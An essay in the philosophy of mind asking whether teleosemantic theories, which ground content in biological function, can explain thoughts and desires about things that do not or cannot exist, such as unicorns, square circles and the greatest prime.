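# Teleosemantics and Nonexistent Objects: Can Biological Function Explain Thoughts About What Does Not or Cannot Exist?

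## Thinking about what does not exist: the problem and its terms

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what a mental state is about by appeal to its biological function, or to the function of the mechanism that makes or uses it. According to these theories, the function of a desire for water is to get its owner to water, much as the function of a heart is to pump blood, and that is why the desire is about water. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions from the 1980s onwards. The approach is most natural for thoughts about things that exist and have mattered to the survival of the animals that think about them. But people also think about unicorns, which do not exist, and square circles, which cannot exist.

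The feature to explain is intentionality, the directedness of mental states at things. (The word has little to do with doing something intentionally.) The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of a thought about a piano and a desire that a mosquito buzz off. Philosophers call the thing a state is about its intentional object, whether or not that thing exists. Bourget and Mendelovici (2024), in *Is Intentionality a Relation*, call what an intentional state represents its content. Content determines how to assess the state. On a bright, cold day, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false. The matching notion for a desire is its satisfaction condition, which is what has to happen to fulfil it. A desire for a unicorn has a satisfaction condition, getting a unicorn, but no existing object.

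### From Brentano to Chisholm

Franz Brentano (1838–1917) revived this medieval idea in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He wrote that every mental phenomenon includes an object within itself, a feature he called intentional inexistence, and that nothing physical has this feature. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that "inexistence" means the object's existence in the mental act, and not non-existence, as many readers have supposed. In 1874 Brentano thought that all science, including physics, studies only appearances, and that nobody can fully know the reality behind them. He regarded a sound as an appearance contained in the hearing of it. Thoughts of Paris and thoughts of Pegasus therefore both had their objects inside them, and Pegasus posed no special difficulty.

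The difficulty came when he gave up that picture. By 1911 he held that the objects of thought are things, and in remarks added to a partial reissue of the book he compared thinking with being larger. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist. But if someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist and the thing need not. He suggested that thinking is perhaps only "quasi-relational", a label that, as Crane points out, is little more than a placeholder for an explanation.

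The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm supplied the standard examples in *Perceiving* (1957). Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there had been no honest men, but he could not sit in his tub unless there was a tub. A horse can want food that nobody will bring, but it cannot eat its oats unless there are oats. Chisholm's own thesis was about language. He counted a simple sentence as intentional if neither it nor its denial implies that the thing it mentions exists, or that it does not. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" is therefore intentional, and "Diogenes sits in his tub" is not. He claimed that we can describe the merely physical world without intentional sentences, but that describing the mind requires either such sentences or a special vocabulary. Fréchette, in *Brentano's Thesis (Revisited)*, traces the habit of reading Brentano as a defender of the irreducibility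 of the mental to the physical largely to Chisholm. The shorter argument about relations, given below, is often named after Brentano, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* suggests that Chisholm's name would be a better label.

1. A physical relation holds only between things that exist.
2. A mental state can be about something that does not exist.
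3. If being about a thing were a physical relation to that thing, then (by 1) whatever a state was about would have to exist.
4. So (by 2 and 3) being about a thing is not a physical relation to that thing.

Examples support premise 1: if the sun shines on a garden, both the sun and the garden exist. The apparent exceptions are mostly comparisons, such as "lions are smaller than dragons". Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, treats this as shorthand for a conditional: if there were dragons, lions would be smaller. Thinking can't be rewritten this way, because a person who is thinking of dragons is doing so now, even though there are no dragons. Graham Priest has complained that philosophers generalise to all relations from a few like hitting. Marchesi (2021), in *A Radical Relationist Solution to the Problem of Intentional Inexistence*, takes up the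 complaint and defends the view that thinking is a genuine relation that can hold to things that do not exist. The complaint is fair against a principle about all relations, but it has less force against premise 1, which covers only physical ones (though Marchesi regards even causation as open to dispute). A relation to unicorns that doesn't require unicorns to exist is also of little use to anyone who wants to explain the mind by natural science.

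Some philosophers have also doubted premise 2. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates argues that whoever holds an opinion of what is not holds an opinion of nothing, and so holds no opinion at all. Kriegel replies to modern versions of this argument that the problem returns. Someone who merely seems to herself to be thinking of dragons is still in a state of seeming to think of dragons, and that state has the same puzzling feature.

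The conclusion excludes only one kind of physical account of intentionality, on which a state is about a thing because of some physical relation, such as causation, between the state and that thing. Intentionality may still be wholly physical. Sainsbury (2017) observes in *Intentional Relations* that thinking about Obama and thinking about Pegasus seem to be the same kind of act, so it would be odd to keep such an account for things that exist and give an unrelated one for things that do not. Kriegel believes that the main naturalistic programme since the late 1970s has assumed a relation between a representation and what it represents, and that the programme may fail for that reason. Teleosemantics does not have to assume such a relation, because what a state is for depends on the state, the mechanisms around it and their history, all of which are real.

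### Functions and their failures

The functions in question are biological. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, but nobody would call that its function. Wright came to accept that the case defeats his original formula. Most writers on teleosemantics therefore bring in selection explicitly. On Neander's definition, the function of a part of an organism is to do what earlier parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, to the spread of their genes) and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the part. Hearts thump as well as pump, but only the pumping explains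 why animals still have hearts. Functions of this sort are called selected-effect functions, or etiological functions, from the Greek word for a cause.

Because the function comes from the history of the type, a particular item can have it without performing it. In the Stanford entry's example, Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if damage has left it unable to secrete any. An item in perfect order can also fail to perform its function because it lacks the right surroundings, as when a sperm cell never meets an egg, which is true of most of them. Talk of malfunction makes sense only because a thing may not do, or even be able to do, what it is for. The norm involved supplies a standard for calling a gland defective but implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

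Millikan saw in this gap a natural counterpart of Brentano's inexistence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, she holds that any biological purpose may go unfulfilled, so a stopped heart is still for pumping. She claims that nothing is about anything unless it has a function, but having a function is not enough, since hearts have one and are not about anything. The parallel is also limited, because a stopped heart owes its function to other hearts that did pump, whereas no earlier desire for a unicorn ever led anybody to one.

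### Five cases

Objects of thought can fail to exist in different ways, and a theory that explains thoughts about one kind may not explain thoughts about another. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006) include Zeus, the golden mountain, the perpetual motion machine and the round square, which differ in kind. Five cases are enough to distinguish the difficulties.

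A person can want a supper that has not been cooked yet and never will be if the gas runs out. That meal does not exist, but countless others have, and hunger led people to them. No unicorn has ever existed, though on the usual view nothing in the description of a unicorn rules one out. Phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, never existed either. But chemists used the concept to explain combustion, and real fires regularly prompted them to use it, until Antoine Lavoisier's work on oxygen displaced it.

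The other two cases are impossible objects. A square has four corners and a circle has none, so anyone who understands the words "square circle" can see that there can't be one. Showing that there can't be a greatest prime number takes a proof. If there were a greatest prime, p, we could multiply together all the primes up to p and add one. Dividing the result by any of those primes would leave a remainder of one, so its prime factors would all be larger than p, which contradicts the assumption that p is the greatest. Someone who doesn't know this argument, which goes back to Euclid, can sincerely look for the greatest prime.

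A square circle, a figure both round and square, is easy to confuse with the old geometric problem of squaring the circle. To square a circle is to construct a square of the same area with ruler and compass alone, in finitely many steps. Such a square exists, with side r√π for a circle of radius r, but it cannot be constructed this way. Starting from a given length, ruler and compass can produce only those multiples of it that are algebraic numbers, solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not algebraic, and it follows that √π is not algebraic either. The people who worked on the problem for some two thousand years wanted a construction that turned out to be impossible, not a square circle. An account that makes sense of their efforts, with their diagrams and partial results, therefore does not explain thoughts about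 the square circle, which hardly anyone has tried to draw.

### The task and the tests

The task is to say, using biological functions alone, what a mental state such as Ann's desire for a unicorn is about. An account succeeds if it does five things.

1. It gives the state a content. If Ann's desire comes out as mere restlessness, about nothing in particular, the account has lost the thing it set out to explain.
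2. It gives the state the right content. A horse does not satisfy Ann's desire, and nor does a horse with a horn glued to its forehead.
3. It tells one impossible object from another. No possible situation contains a square circle and none contains a greatest prime, yet someone may hunt for the prime for years and care nothing about the circle. An account that can mark such differences is hyperintensional; one that identifies a content with the set of possible situations in which it holds cannot mark them.
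4. It leaves room for error. A belief must be able to be false, and a person must be able to take one thing for another.
5. It does not presuppose content. The functions it uses must not depend on anybody's beliefs, desires or intentions.

It is hard to define meaning in a way that leaves room for error, as Chisholm showed in discussing a proposal by Rudolf Carnap. Carnap defined the meaning of a word for a speaker as, roughly, the condition that an object must fulfil for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog and is willing to call it "Hund". By Carnap's definition, the fox fulfils the condition for "Hund", so Karl has made no mistake. The definition could be changed to the condition that objects fulfil more often than not when Karl applies the word, but this still fails if he believes in unicorns and, on the one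 occasion when he thinks he sees one, is looking at a horse. The horse then fulfils the condition for "Einhorn". The problem is severe for empty concepts, those that apply to nothing, because every application of such a concept to an actual thing is a mistake, so there are no correct applications from which to determine its content.

The ban on presupposing content rules out appeals to the functions of artefacts. A trackpad is for moving a cursor because its designer intended it to be, and the designer's intention already has content. But intentional notions can also slip in unnoticed. Chisholm considered defining an expectation as a bodily state that would be fulfilled if the expected event occurred and disrupted if it did not. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. He may meet her and take her for somebody else, meet a stranger and take the stranger for his aunt,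 or meet her there while believing that he is at the bus terminal. In each case, his satisfaction or surprise fails to match whether the expected event occurred. The definition could be repaired by requiring that Jones recognise his aunt and know where he is, but this brings back perceiving and believing, which the definition was supposed to help explain. Chisholm allowed that some simple expectancies in animals and infants, perhaps that of a dog that hears the dinner bell, might be definable in this way. An account of what fulfils a human desire also risks presupposing the intentional notions it is meant to explain.

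### Why desire is the hardest case

Perceptions and many beliefs are caused by the things they are about, so a theory can start from how they arise. A desire usually comes before its object, so the natural functional account looks to its effects and treats its function as bringing about whatever would satisfy it. This works for the desire for a meal not yet cooked, since earlier desires of the same type did lead to meals. But no desire for a unicorn has ever produced one, and no desire for a square circle could, so selection has had no successes to favour. Beliefs are easier to explain here. The belief that there are no square circles is true, and it can benefit its owner by saving effort.

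The objection that nobody really desires the impossible looks weak for conceptual impossibilities such as the greatest prime. A schoolchild who has never seen Euclid's proof can want to find the greatest prime, spend an afternoon on the calculations, and be disappointed to learn that there isn't one. Aristotle held something close to the objection about choice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a man who claimed to choose something impossible would seem silly, though he might well wish for something impossible, such as immortality. But immortality is out of reach because of what living bodies are like, and *Non-Epicurean Desires* (Schang 2016) distinguishes desires that run up against physical limits from desires for conceptual impossibilities, such as a square circle.

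## How a biological function fixes what a state is about

When a small dark object moves across a frog's visual field, the frog shoots out its tongue. A brain state links what the frog sees to this response, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state represents. The case is simple enough to show how teleosemantic theories assign contents and where they disagree. Most of them assign contents in three steps.

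1. Pick out the state, the mechanism that produces it and the mechanism that uses it. In the frog, the visual system is the producer. The mechanism that aims and fires the tongue is the user, which Millikan calls the consumer.
2. Find the effect that led natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, to preserve these mechanisms. Ancestral frogs that had them caught flies, ate, and left more offspring than frogs that lacked them.
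3. Read the content off that history. A desire is for the effect that earlier desires of its type produced and that explains why the type persists. A perception or belief is about a condition. On some theories this is the condition that the producer has the function of registering, and on others it is the condition that lets the consumer's behaviour succeed.

None of the steps mentions what anybody thinks or wants, so the procedure does not presuppose content, but it needs an exact notion of function.

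### Selected effects

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, argued that biology needs a notion of function that allows for malfunction, and that such a notion must be historical. Her definition, set out above, therefore counts as a part's functions only the effects that led natural selection to preserve parts of its type. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines an insect whose camouflage delights a child, whose laughter then frightens off a bird. The colouring saved the insect by amusing the child, but its function is still to hide insects, because that is why they have it. A part can also lose a function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flight, but flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection, which includes the routine removal of harmful mutations.

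Neander's definition covers inherited traits. Many human desires and concepts are not inherited, so teleosemantics needs something broader. A pigeon that has learned to press a bar does so because pressing it brought food before, and Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, counts this as selection within a single life. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a definition that also covers customs, words and tools. Very roughly, an item A has F as a proper function if one of these conditions holds:

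- A is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F partly because of the properties copied, and A exists because they did F;
- A is the product of a device that had the function of doing F in its circumstances, and that normally does F by making an item like A.

The condition about products gives functions to things with no ancestors of their own. Millikan calls these derived functions, and theories of new concepts rely heavily on them.

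Millikan argues that a thing's function depends on its history, even though its present powers are much easier to examine. A can opener that can't open any can, however hard somebody forces it, is still a can opener. A defender of present powers could reply that it would work under normal conditions, but then has to explain which conditions those are. Defining them as the conditions in which it works properly would be circular. They can't be average conditions either, because if somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and the last mouse's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. The relevant conditions are those in which the behaviour of earlier mice actually helped them survive, so identifying them requires history.

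Neander defends the definition as an analysis of the concept biologists use, while Millikan offers it as a theory of what functions are, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O. Millikan can therefore dismiss the objection that William Harvey discovered what hearts are for without knowing about natural selection, since people also recognised water before they knew any chemistry. She also accepts that an exact double of a living person, formed by chance, would have no functions, which other theorists have taken as a reason to define functions without reference to history.

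### Contents from the producer

A theory needs some way to separate the causes a belief is about from its other causes, and the effects a desire is for from its other effects. Functions are supposed to provide this. If a belief were about whatever causes it, then, as Papineau points out, the belief that there is an ice cream in front of you would also be about the plastic ice creams that can cause it. This is the problem Chisholm found with the fox and the word "Hund". Similarly, acting on a desire has all sorts of unintended consequences, and the desire is not for those.

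In Dretske's terms, a state of type R indicates a condition C when C holds and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, so indication alone can't explain error. In 1986 he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which allows for error because a state can fail to perform its function.

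Dretske then found a difficulty in his own proposal. Some sea-dwelling bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment that is relatively free of oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them upwards to their deaths. This is misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do perfectly. Selection gives no reason to prefer one description, because earlier bacteria found the sediment by following the field. Dretske concluded that a state has a determinate content only in a creature that can learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories notes, this requirement appears to rule out misrepresentation in innate perceptual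 systems, which is hard to believe, and Dretske later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Neander kept the emphasis on the producer and replaced indicating with responding. To respond to something is to be caused by it to do something else. If selection favoured visual systems in which red things cause a certain state, that state represents red. This also raises the problem of how far out into the world the content reaches. A frog's visual system responds to an object by responding to the light the object reflects, so selection favoured both responses. Neander adds that selection favoured the response to light as a means to the response to the object, so the state represents the object. Price and Artiga have questioned whether this addition fits her basic idea. Schulte thinks it does, but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell.

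The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* traces part of Neander's argument to the practice of cognitive science. Researchers explain perception by saying that parts of the brain have the function of carrying or using information. A representation must be about something and must be able to be wrong. Information is always about something but can't be false. A function need not be about anything, but it can go unfulfilled, so a function of carrying information has both features. The argument supports her theory only for the sensory systems that such research describes. A thought about tomorrow can't have been caused by tomorrow, and Neander does not claim that her theory covers such thoughts.

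### Contents from the consumer

Millikan's main question is what must be the case for the user of a representation to succeed. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and beavers nearby dive for cover. Diving saves lives when there is danger but otherwise wastes energy. To explain why earlier beavers benefited from diving, we therefore have to mention that the slaps corresponded to danger at that place and time, and that danger is what a slap represents. The correspondence has to be systematic. A slap at another place or time represents danger there and then, and the direction and length of the run in a honey bee's dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar.

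She calls the conditions in such explanations "Normal", with a capital letter to show that they are historical and need not be usual. The beavers also needed oxygen and gravity on every past occasion, but commentators have pointed out that these were present whether or not any beaver slapped its tail, and a slap represents only what is specific to it.

Because success explains the content, a representation can be false most of the time. Papineau illustrates this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. He supposes, without claiming it is true, that clouds and aeroplanes set off the great majority of eagle calls. An oversensitive alarm is still useful, because looking up at a cloud takes only a moment, while a monkey that ignores an eagle may die. All the benefit comes from the calls that eagles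 prompt, so the call means "eagle". This is a large advantage over Dretske's original notion, on which R has to guarantee C.

Papineau's own theory starts from desires. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that it has the biological purpose of producing, which means that some process of selection favoured that type of desire, or the ability to form it, because it produced that effect. Beliefs have no results of their own. They help to produce whatever the desires acting alongside them are for, and so they get their contents at one remove:

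*The truth condition of a belief is the condition which guarantees that actions based on the belief satisfy the desires behind those actions.*

Suppose a man wants food and a certain belief leads him to open the fridge. Opening it is guaranteed to get him food if there is food inside, so his belief is that there is food in the fridge.

Without functions, the account would be circular. If satisfaction were defined as what results when the beliefs behind an action are true, truth and satisfaction would each depend on the other. We could then reinterpret a woman's desire for coffee as a desire for tea, and her belief that there is coffee in the pot as a belief that there is tea in it. Pouring from the pot would still satisfy her desire if her belief were true. The history of the desire rules out the tea interpretation, because earlier desires of that type led people to coffee.

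Actions usually depend on several beliefs. The man also has to be right about where the fridge is. Papineau responds by assigning truth conditions to all of a person's beliefs at once, as one solves simultaneous equations. John Perry raised the harder objection that even a complete set of true beliefs doesn't guarantee success, because success also depends on things the man may have no beliefs about, such as gravity. Philosophers have proposed several amendments to the account but have not agreed on one.

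A desire for food also has a chain of effects, from movements to eating, the uptake of nutrients and finally offspring, and selection favoured it for all of these. Papineau argues that each component of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it contributes when one analyses the larger system into its parts. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If the heart pumps blood that carries no oxygen, the fault may lie with the lungs. In the same way, he argues, a desire for water has performed its function once it has got water into the body, even if the stomach then malfunctions.

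By 2016 he had also extended the theory to animals without beliefs or desires. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's specific function is to achieve an end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B leads to E.

### The frog and the pellet

Suppose the frog snaps at an air-gun pellet that crosses its visual field. On every theory, the frog's brain state does not mean "pellet" or "fly or pellet", even if pellets reliably trigger it, because no frog ever left more offspring by catching pellets. The theories disagree about what the state does mean, and so about whether it misrepresents the pellet.

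| Theory | What fixes the content | What the state represents | Is the snap at the pellet based on an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | What the state has the function of indicating, in a creature that can learn new routes to the same thing | Nothing determinate, if the response is inborn | No clear answer |
| Neander | What the visual system has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No |
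| Millikan | What the prey-catching mechanism needs if it is to feed the frog as it fed the frog's ancestors | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau (2016) | What ensures that the prey-catching mechanism achieves its specific end | A flying insect | Yes |

On Neander's theory, the state can still be mistaken, but in different cases, such as when something large and looming produces it. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, do try to catch all sorts of things, including the experimenter's hand and their own limbs.

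Jerry Fodor used the frog in 1990 to argue that functions can't fix contents. If all and only the small, dark, moving things where frogs live were flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things would be equally good for frogs, and we could choose to describe the mechanism as a detector of either. But a naturalistic theory can't let content depend on our choice of description. Millikan and Papineau answer that the two descriptions are not equally good, since a frog gains nothing from a speck of dirt. Neander answers that the frog's eyes can't detect whether a thing is nutritious or is a fly, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Both replies give the frog's state a definite content, but they disagree about what that content is.

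The disagreement persists because selection favoured the frog's mechanism for a series of effects. It responded to small dark things and thereby caught flies, which fed the frog, which lived to breed. Each effect contributed to the next, so a theory that picks one of them as the content needs a reason for not picking a later one. Neander pressed this point against Millikan with the male hoverfly, which chases females. Only females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs helped spread his ancestors' genes. If the content includes everything that success required, a male that chases an infertile female misrepresents her. Likewise, the frog's state would mean something like "uninfected food with no crow standing by". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system would then have to be sensitive to signals that carry information about infections and crows, and that there are no such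 signals. Martínez has disputed this, arguing that producers can generally detect such specific conditions in the relevant sense. Millikan's reply also makes the content depend partly on the producer, and it is unclear whether her original theory allowed for that.

Papineau's specific functions are meant to stop the slide without appealing to the producer. If the frog catches a fly and cannot swallow it, some other part is at fault, so the prey-catching mechanism is only for catching flying insects. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, objects that no other part of the frog has the job of ensuring that its insects aren't poisonous. By Papineau's reasoning, the mechanism might therefore be for catching non-poisonous flying insects. The objection seems right, because Papineau's reasoning limits the mechanism's function only where another part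 can be at fault.

Neander argues, against both Millikan and Papineau, that a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has done just what its visual system evolved to do, so it is odd to say it made a mistake. People often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but she suggests this is only because they draw inferences, and a sound method of inference can lead to a false conclusion. Papineau replies that a trait can fail to perform its function without malfunctioning, simply because its surroundings are unhelpful, as happens to nearly all sperm. He is right about functions in general, but the comparison doesn't settle which part of the frog has the function that fixes the content, since the tongue has failed to get food but the eyes, on Neander's account, have not failed at anything.

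Paul Pietroski devised a case in 1992 as an objection to consumer-based theories. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. At dawn they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, although today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and would approach a crowd of them around a red flag. Millikan accepted the result. Papineau argues that readers imagine more than the story contains. If the kimu used the state for many purposes, such as finding apples or avoiding blood, the condition common to all those successes might well be redness. But if the state only ever leads them away from danger, it is not so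 strange to say that it represents safety.

The frog's state may have no single content. Bergman argues for this partly by comparing it to vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald, but the word "bald" is still useful and certainly does not apply to a man with a full head of hair. In the same way, "small dark thing", "fly" and "food" are all candidates for the content of the frog's state, and "pellet" and "helicopter" are not. His evidence is that, after decades of argument, theorists still disagree even about which answer a good theory should give. He thinks the best explanation is that each of them has picked out a real feature of the state. People who want to explain the frog's behaviour pick "food", and people who want to describe what its eyes can tell apart pick "small dark thing".

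The same indeterminacy would be more worrying in human thoughts, because nobody could then say whether a hungry person wanted a supper or merely nutrients. Bergman argues that human beliefs do not have this problem because they take part in inferences, and that even a simple teleosemantic theory gives them determinate contents. Papineau's reply about the kimu suggests that this is because the more uses a state has, the fewer conditions could explain its success in all of them. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, a reply to Daniel Dennett, also holds that where it is unclear what selection favoured, the unclarity is local and does not spread to contents in general. This view is plausible, but it is much less fully worked out than the case of the frog. Thoughts about unicorns raise a different difficulty, because there are no unicorns for them to be about, whereas the frog's state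 had several real candidates.

### A supper that nobody cooks

The procedure easily handles the uncooked supper. Suppose a woman wants her supper and puts a pan on the stove, but the gas runs out and she goes to bed without eating. Her desire still has the function of getting her a meal, because earlier desires of that type led people to food. None of the three steps requires her meal to exist.

Millikan (2000), in *Naturalizing intentionality*, uses this observation to answer Brentano. She takes him to have held that what distinguishes the mental is a capacity to stand in a relation to something nonexistent, as a false belief seems to stand in a relation to a fact that does not obtain. (On Crane's reading, this view is closer to Chisholm's than to Brentano's.) She replies that things without minds can also have functions they fail to perform. A stomach is for digesting food, and the reflex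 that shuts the eyelids is for keeping out sand. If the stomach is diseased or the eyelids close too late, the digested food or the sand-free eye never comes about. The stomach and the reflex are then in the position that was supposed to be unique to minds.

Millikan rejects the objection that a stomach has a purpose only by analogy with things people design, and so has only an analogue of intentionality. She replies that this assumes what it has to prove, that real purposes are mental, and doesn't explain why a stomach with analogical intentionality isn't even analogically about anything. Aboutness therefore takes more than a function. She claims that it arises when a state explicitly represents the purpose, meaning that the state belongs to a range of alternatives, each of which guides the same cooperating mechanisms towards a different result, so that differences among the states correspond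 to differences among the results. For example, wanting supper, wanting a drink and wanting to sleep each steer a woman's planning and movements differently, and her wanting supper is definite partly because she could have wanted something else. A stomach has a function, but it has no range of possible states that would give it different functions.

Beliefs need separate treatment. Suppose the woman believed that there was gas in the bottle. On Millikan's account, the content of this belief is the condition that explains how beliefs of that kind have helped people get what they were after. It is not a result the belief has the function of bringing about, since the belief has no function of filling bottles. This time the condition did not hold, so the belief is false, and there is no need for a nonexistent gas for it to be related to.

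Millikan can therefore accept the argument about relations set out above. The apparent relation to an absent thing is a purpose that the state has because of its past, and a satisfied desire for supper gets its content in the same way. But this answer depends on Millikan's requirement that a thing with a proper function must have had predecessors that performed that function, or must come from a mechanism whose predecessors performed theirs. A desire for a missing supper can meet this requirement because there were many earlier suppers.

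## Why selection history gives no content for an impossible object

The woman who went to bed without supper wanted something that earlier desires like hers had often brought about. Suppose a man called Leo wants a square circle. Nobody before him ever got one, so it is hard to see how selection could have given his desire that content. The argument has five steps.

1. A type of state has the function of producing an effect only if earlier states of that type produced it and selection preserved the type because they did.
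2. No state has ever led anybody to a square circle.
3. So (by 1 and 2) no state has the function of getting its owner a square circle.
4. A desire is for whatever it has the function of producing.
5. So (by 3 and 4) no desire is for a square circle.

Anyone who thinks that Leo does want a square circle has to reject step 1, step 2 or step 4.

### Rare success and no success

Step 1 applies the selected-effect definition of function to mental states. According to *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics*, the overwhelming majority of teleosemantic theorists define functions by their history in this way. Those who instead define functions by what a trait would contribute can reject the step.

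Step 1 does not rule out functions that usually go unfulfilled, like that of sperm. Suppose a trait reduces its owner's fitness by c on every occasion and raises it by b on a fraction f of occasions. Other things being equal, selection favours the trait if f × b is greater than c. If b is a billion times c, one success in a hundred million is enough. But if f is zero, f × b is zero however large b is, and the benefit never offsets c. The trait may still persist as a by-product, or because it does something else useful, but not because of an effect it has never had.

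Millikan's theory works in the same way. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, takes it to imply that the capacity for desire spread because people sometimes got what they wanted, even though many desires are never satisfied. There is no exact number of successes at which an effect starts to explain why a trait persists, and some traits may be borderline, but an effect that has never occurred clearly cannot explain a trait's persistence.

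Step 2 holds as long as "circle" has its ordinary meaning. In taxicab geometry, where we measure distance along a grid of streets, the points at a fixed distance from a given point form a square, and this square meets the definition of a circle. But it isn't round, so it isn't what Leo is trying to draw. Changing how we measure distance won't produce a greatest prime either.

Describing Leo's desire more broadly, as a desire for a figure, would get round step 2, since plenty of people who wanted figures have drawn them, but it would give the desire the wrong content. Polo Camacho and Symons, in *Millikan’s biological explanation of mental representation*, point out that novelty depends on description. The rabbit a coyote is chasing may be one it has never met, but it is also just another rabbit. If Leo wanted only a figure, though, a triangle would satisfy him. "A square" is closer but still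 wrong, because a plain square, which he could have drawn hours ago, would not satisfy him.

### Functions that the desire does have

Step 4 has an awkward consequence even when a desire for the impossible does some good. Suppose a schoolchild hunts for the greatest prime, gets better at arithmetic, wins the teacher's praise and keeps hunting because of the praise. Learning counts as a kind of selection, so the desire now has the function of getting praise. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau imagines a woman who keeps going back to one spot in a park without knowing whether she goes for the flowers or the restful atmosphere. He holds that she wants whichever earlier effect led to the desire being preserved. That is believable because nothing else about her settles what she wants. The same reasoning would make praise the object of the child's desire, but the child can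 say what a greatest prime would be and knows that praise isn't one.

Some accounts of satisfaction don't rely on selection, but they do no better with impossible objects. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1921, roughly, that a desire is for whatever ends it. Wittgenstein objected, in a remark that Shaw quotes, that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, then on this account he had wanted the punch. Russell's account has the same problem with the search for the greatest prime. Euclid's proof that there isn't one usually ends the search, but the person searching was not hoping for that proof.

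Critics such as Berent Enç and Barry Loewer have attacked step 4 with desires for less exotic things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories lists several, and the definition fails at a different point in each. John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree and easily could, but there is no earlier desire of that type. A desire to commit suicide can bring about its object, but not in a way that selection would favor. Sunny weather is common and often does people good, but wanting it doesn't cause it. Nobody who wanted to change the past has ever changed it. So step 4 needs repair, or at least a supplement, even if we set square circles aside.

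### Unicorns and square circles

The five steps work equally well if we replace "square circle" with "unicorn", but unicorns could have had a history, even though they have none. We can consistently describe a past in which some people wanted unicorns, caught them, rode them and prospered, so that the desire for unicorns spread. We can't describe a matching past for the square circle, because it would have to include a figure that has corners and has none. A defender can therefore explain how a desire for unicorns could have acquired its function, but nobody can do the same for Leo's desire.

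Unlike an impossible object, a unicorn might one day exist. A genetic engineer may produce something that deserves the name, and some desires for unicorns will then have succeeded. It would be odd, though, if those desires acquired their content only at that point. Before December 1903, nobody had flown a powered aeroplane that a pilot could control. If steps 1 and 4 were both right, the Wright brothers did not want such an aeroplane while they were building it, and nobody could want one until they had succeeded. This is reason enough to think that the two steps are not both right, even without considering impossible objects.

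Polo Camacho and Symons report that the teleosemantic theorists Justin Garson and Papineau draw on Millikan's later work to explain how people can think about things their ancestors never met, such as toasters and smartphones. On this account, when somebody meets a new kind of thing, selection within that person's lifetime builds a mechanism for keeping track of it. This explains thoughts about toasters because there are toasters to keep track of, but it doesn't explain Ann's desire for a unicorn or what the Wrights wanted in 1902. An account that covered those two might still not cover Leo's desire, which can never succeed even once.

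### The same difficulty for beliefs

On Millikan's theory, a belief gets its content from a condition, not from an effect. It represents whatever such beliefs corresponded to on the occasions when their consumers succeeded. Suppose that Leo, misled by his own untidy drawing, comes to believe that here is a square circle. Such beliefs have never corresponded to a square circle. If there were no successful occasions, Leo's belief has no content. If there were some, something else explains them. Perhaps people in Leo's workshop have used such beliefs to pick out squares with rounded corners, and have reliably fetched the right piece of wood. Leo's belief then means that here is a square with rounded corners, and it may well be true, although a belief that here is a square circle should always be false.

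Starting from the producer, as Dretske and Neander do, doesn't help, because no producer has ever indicated a square circle or responded to one.

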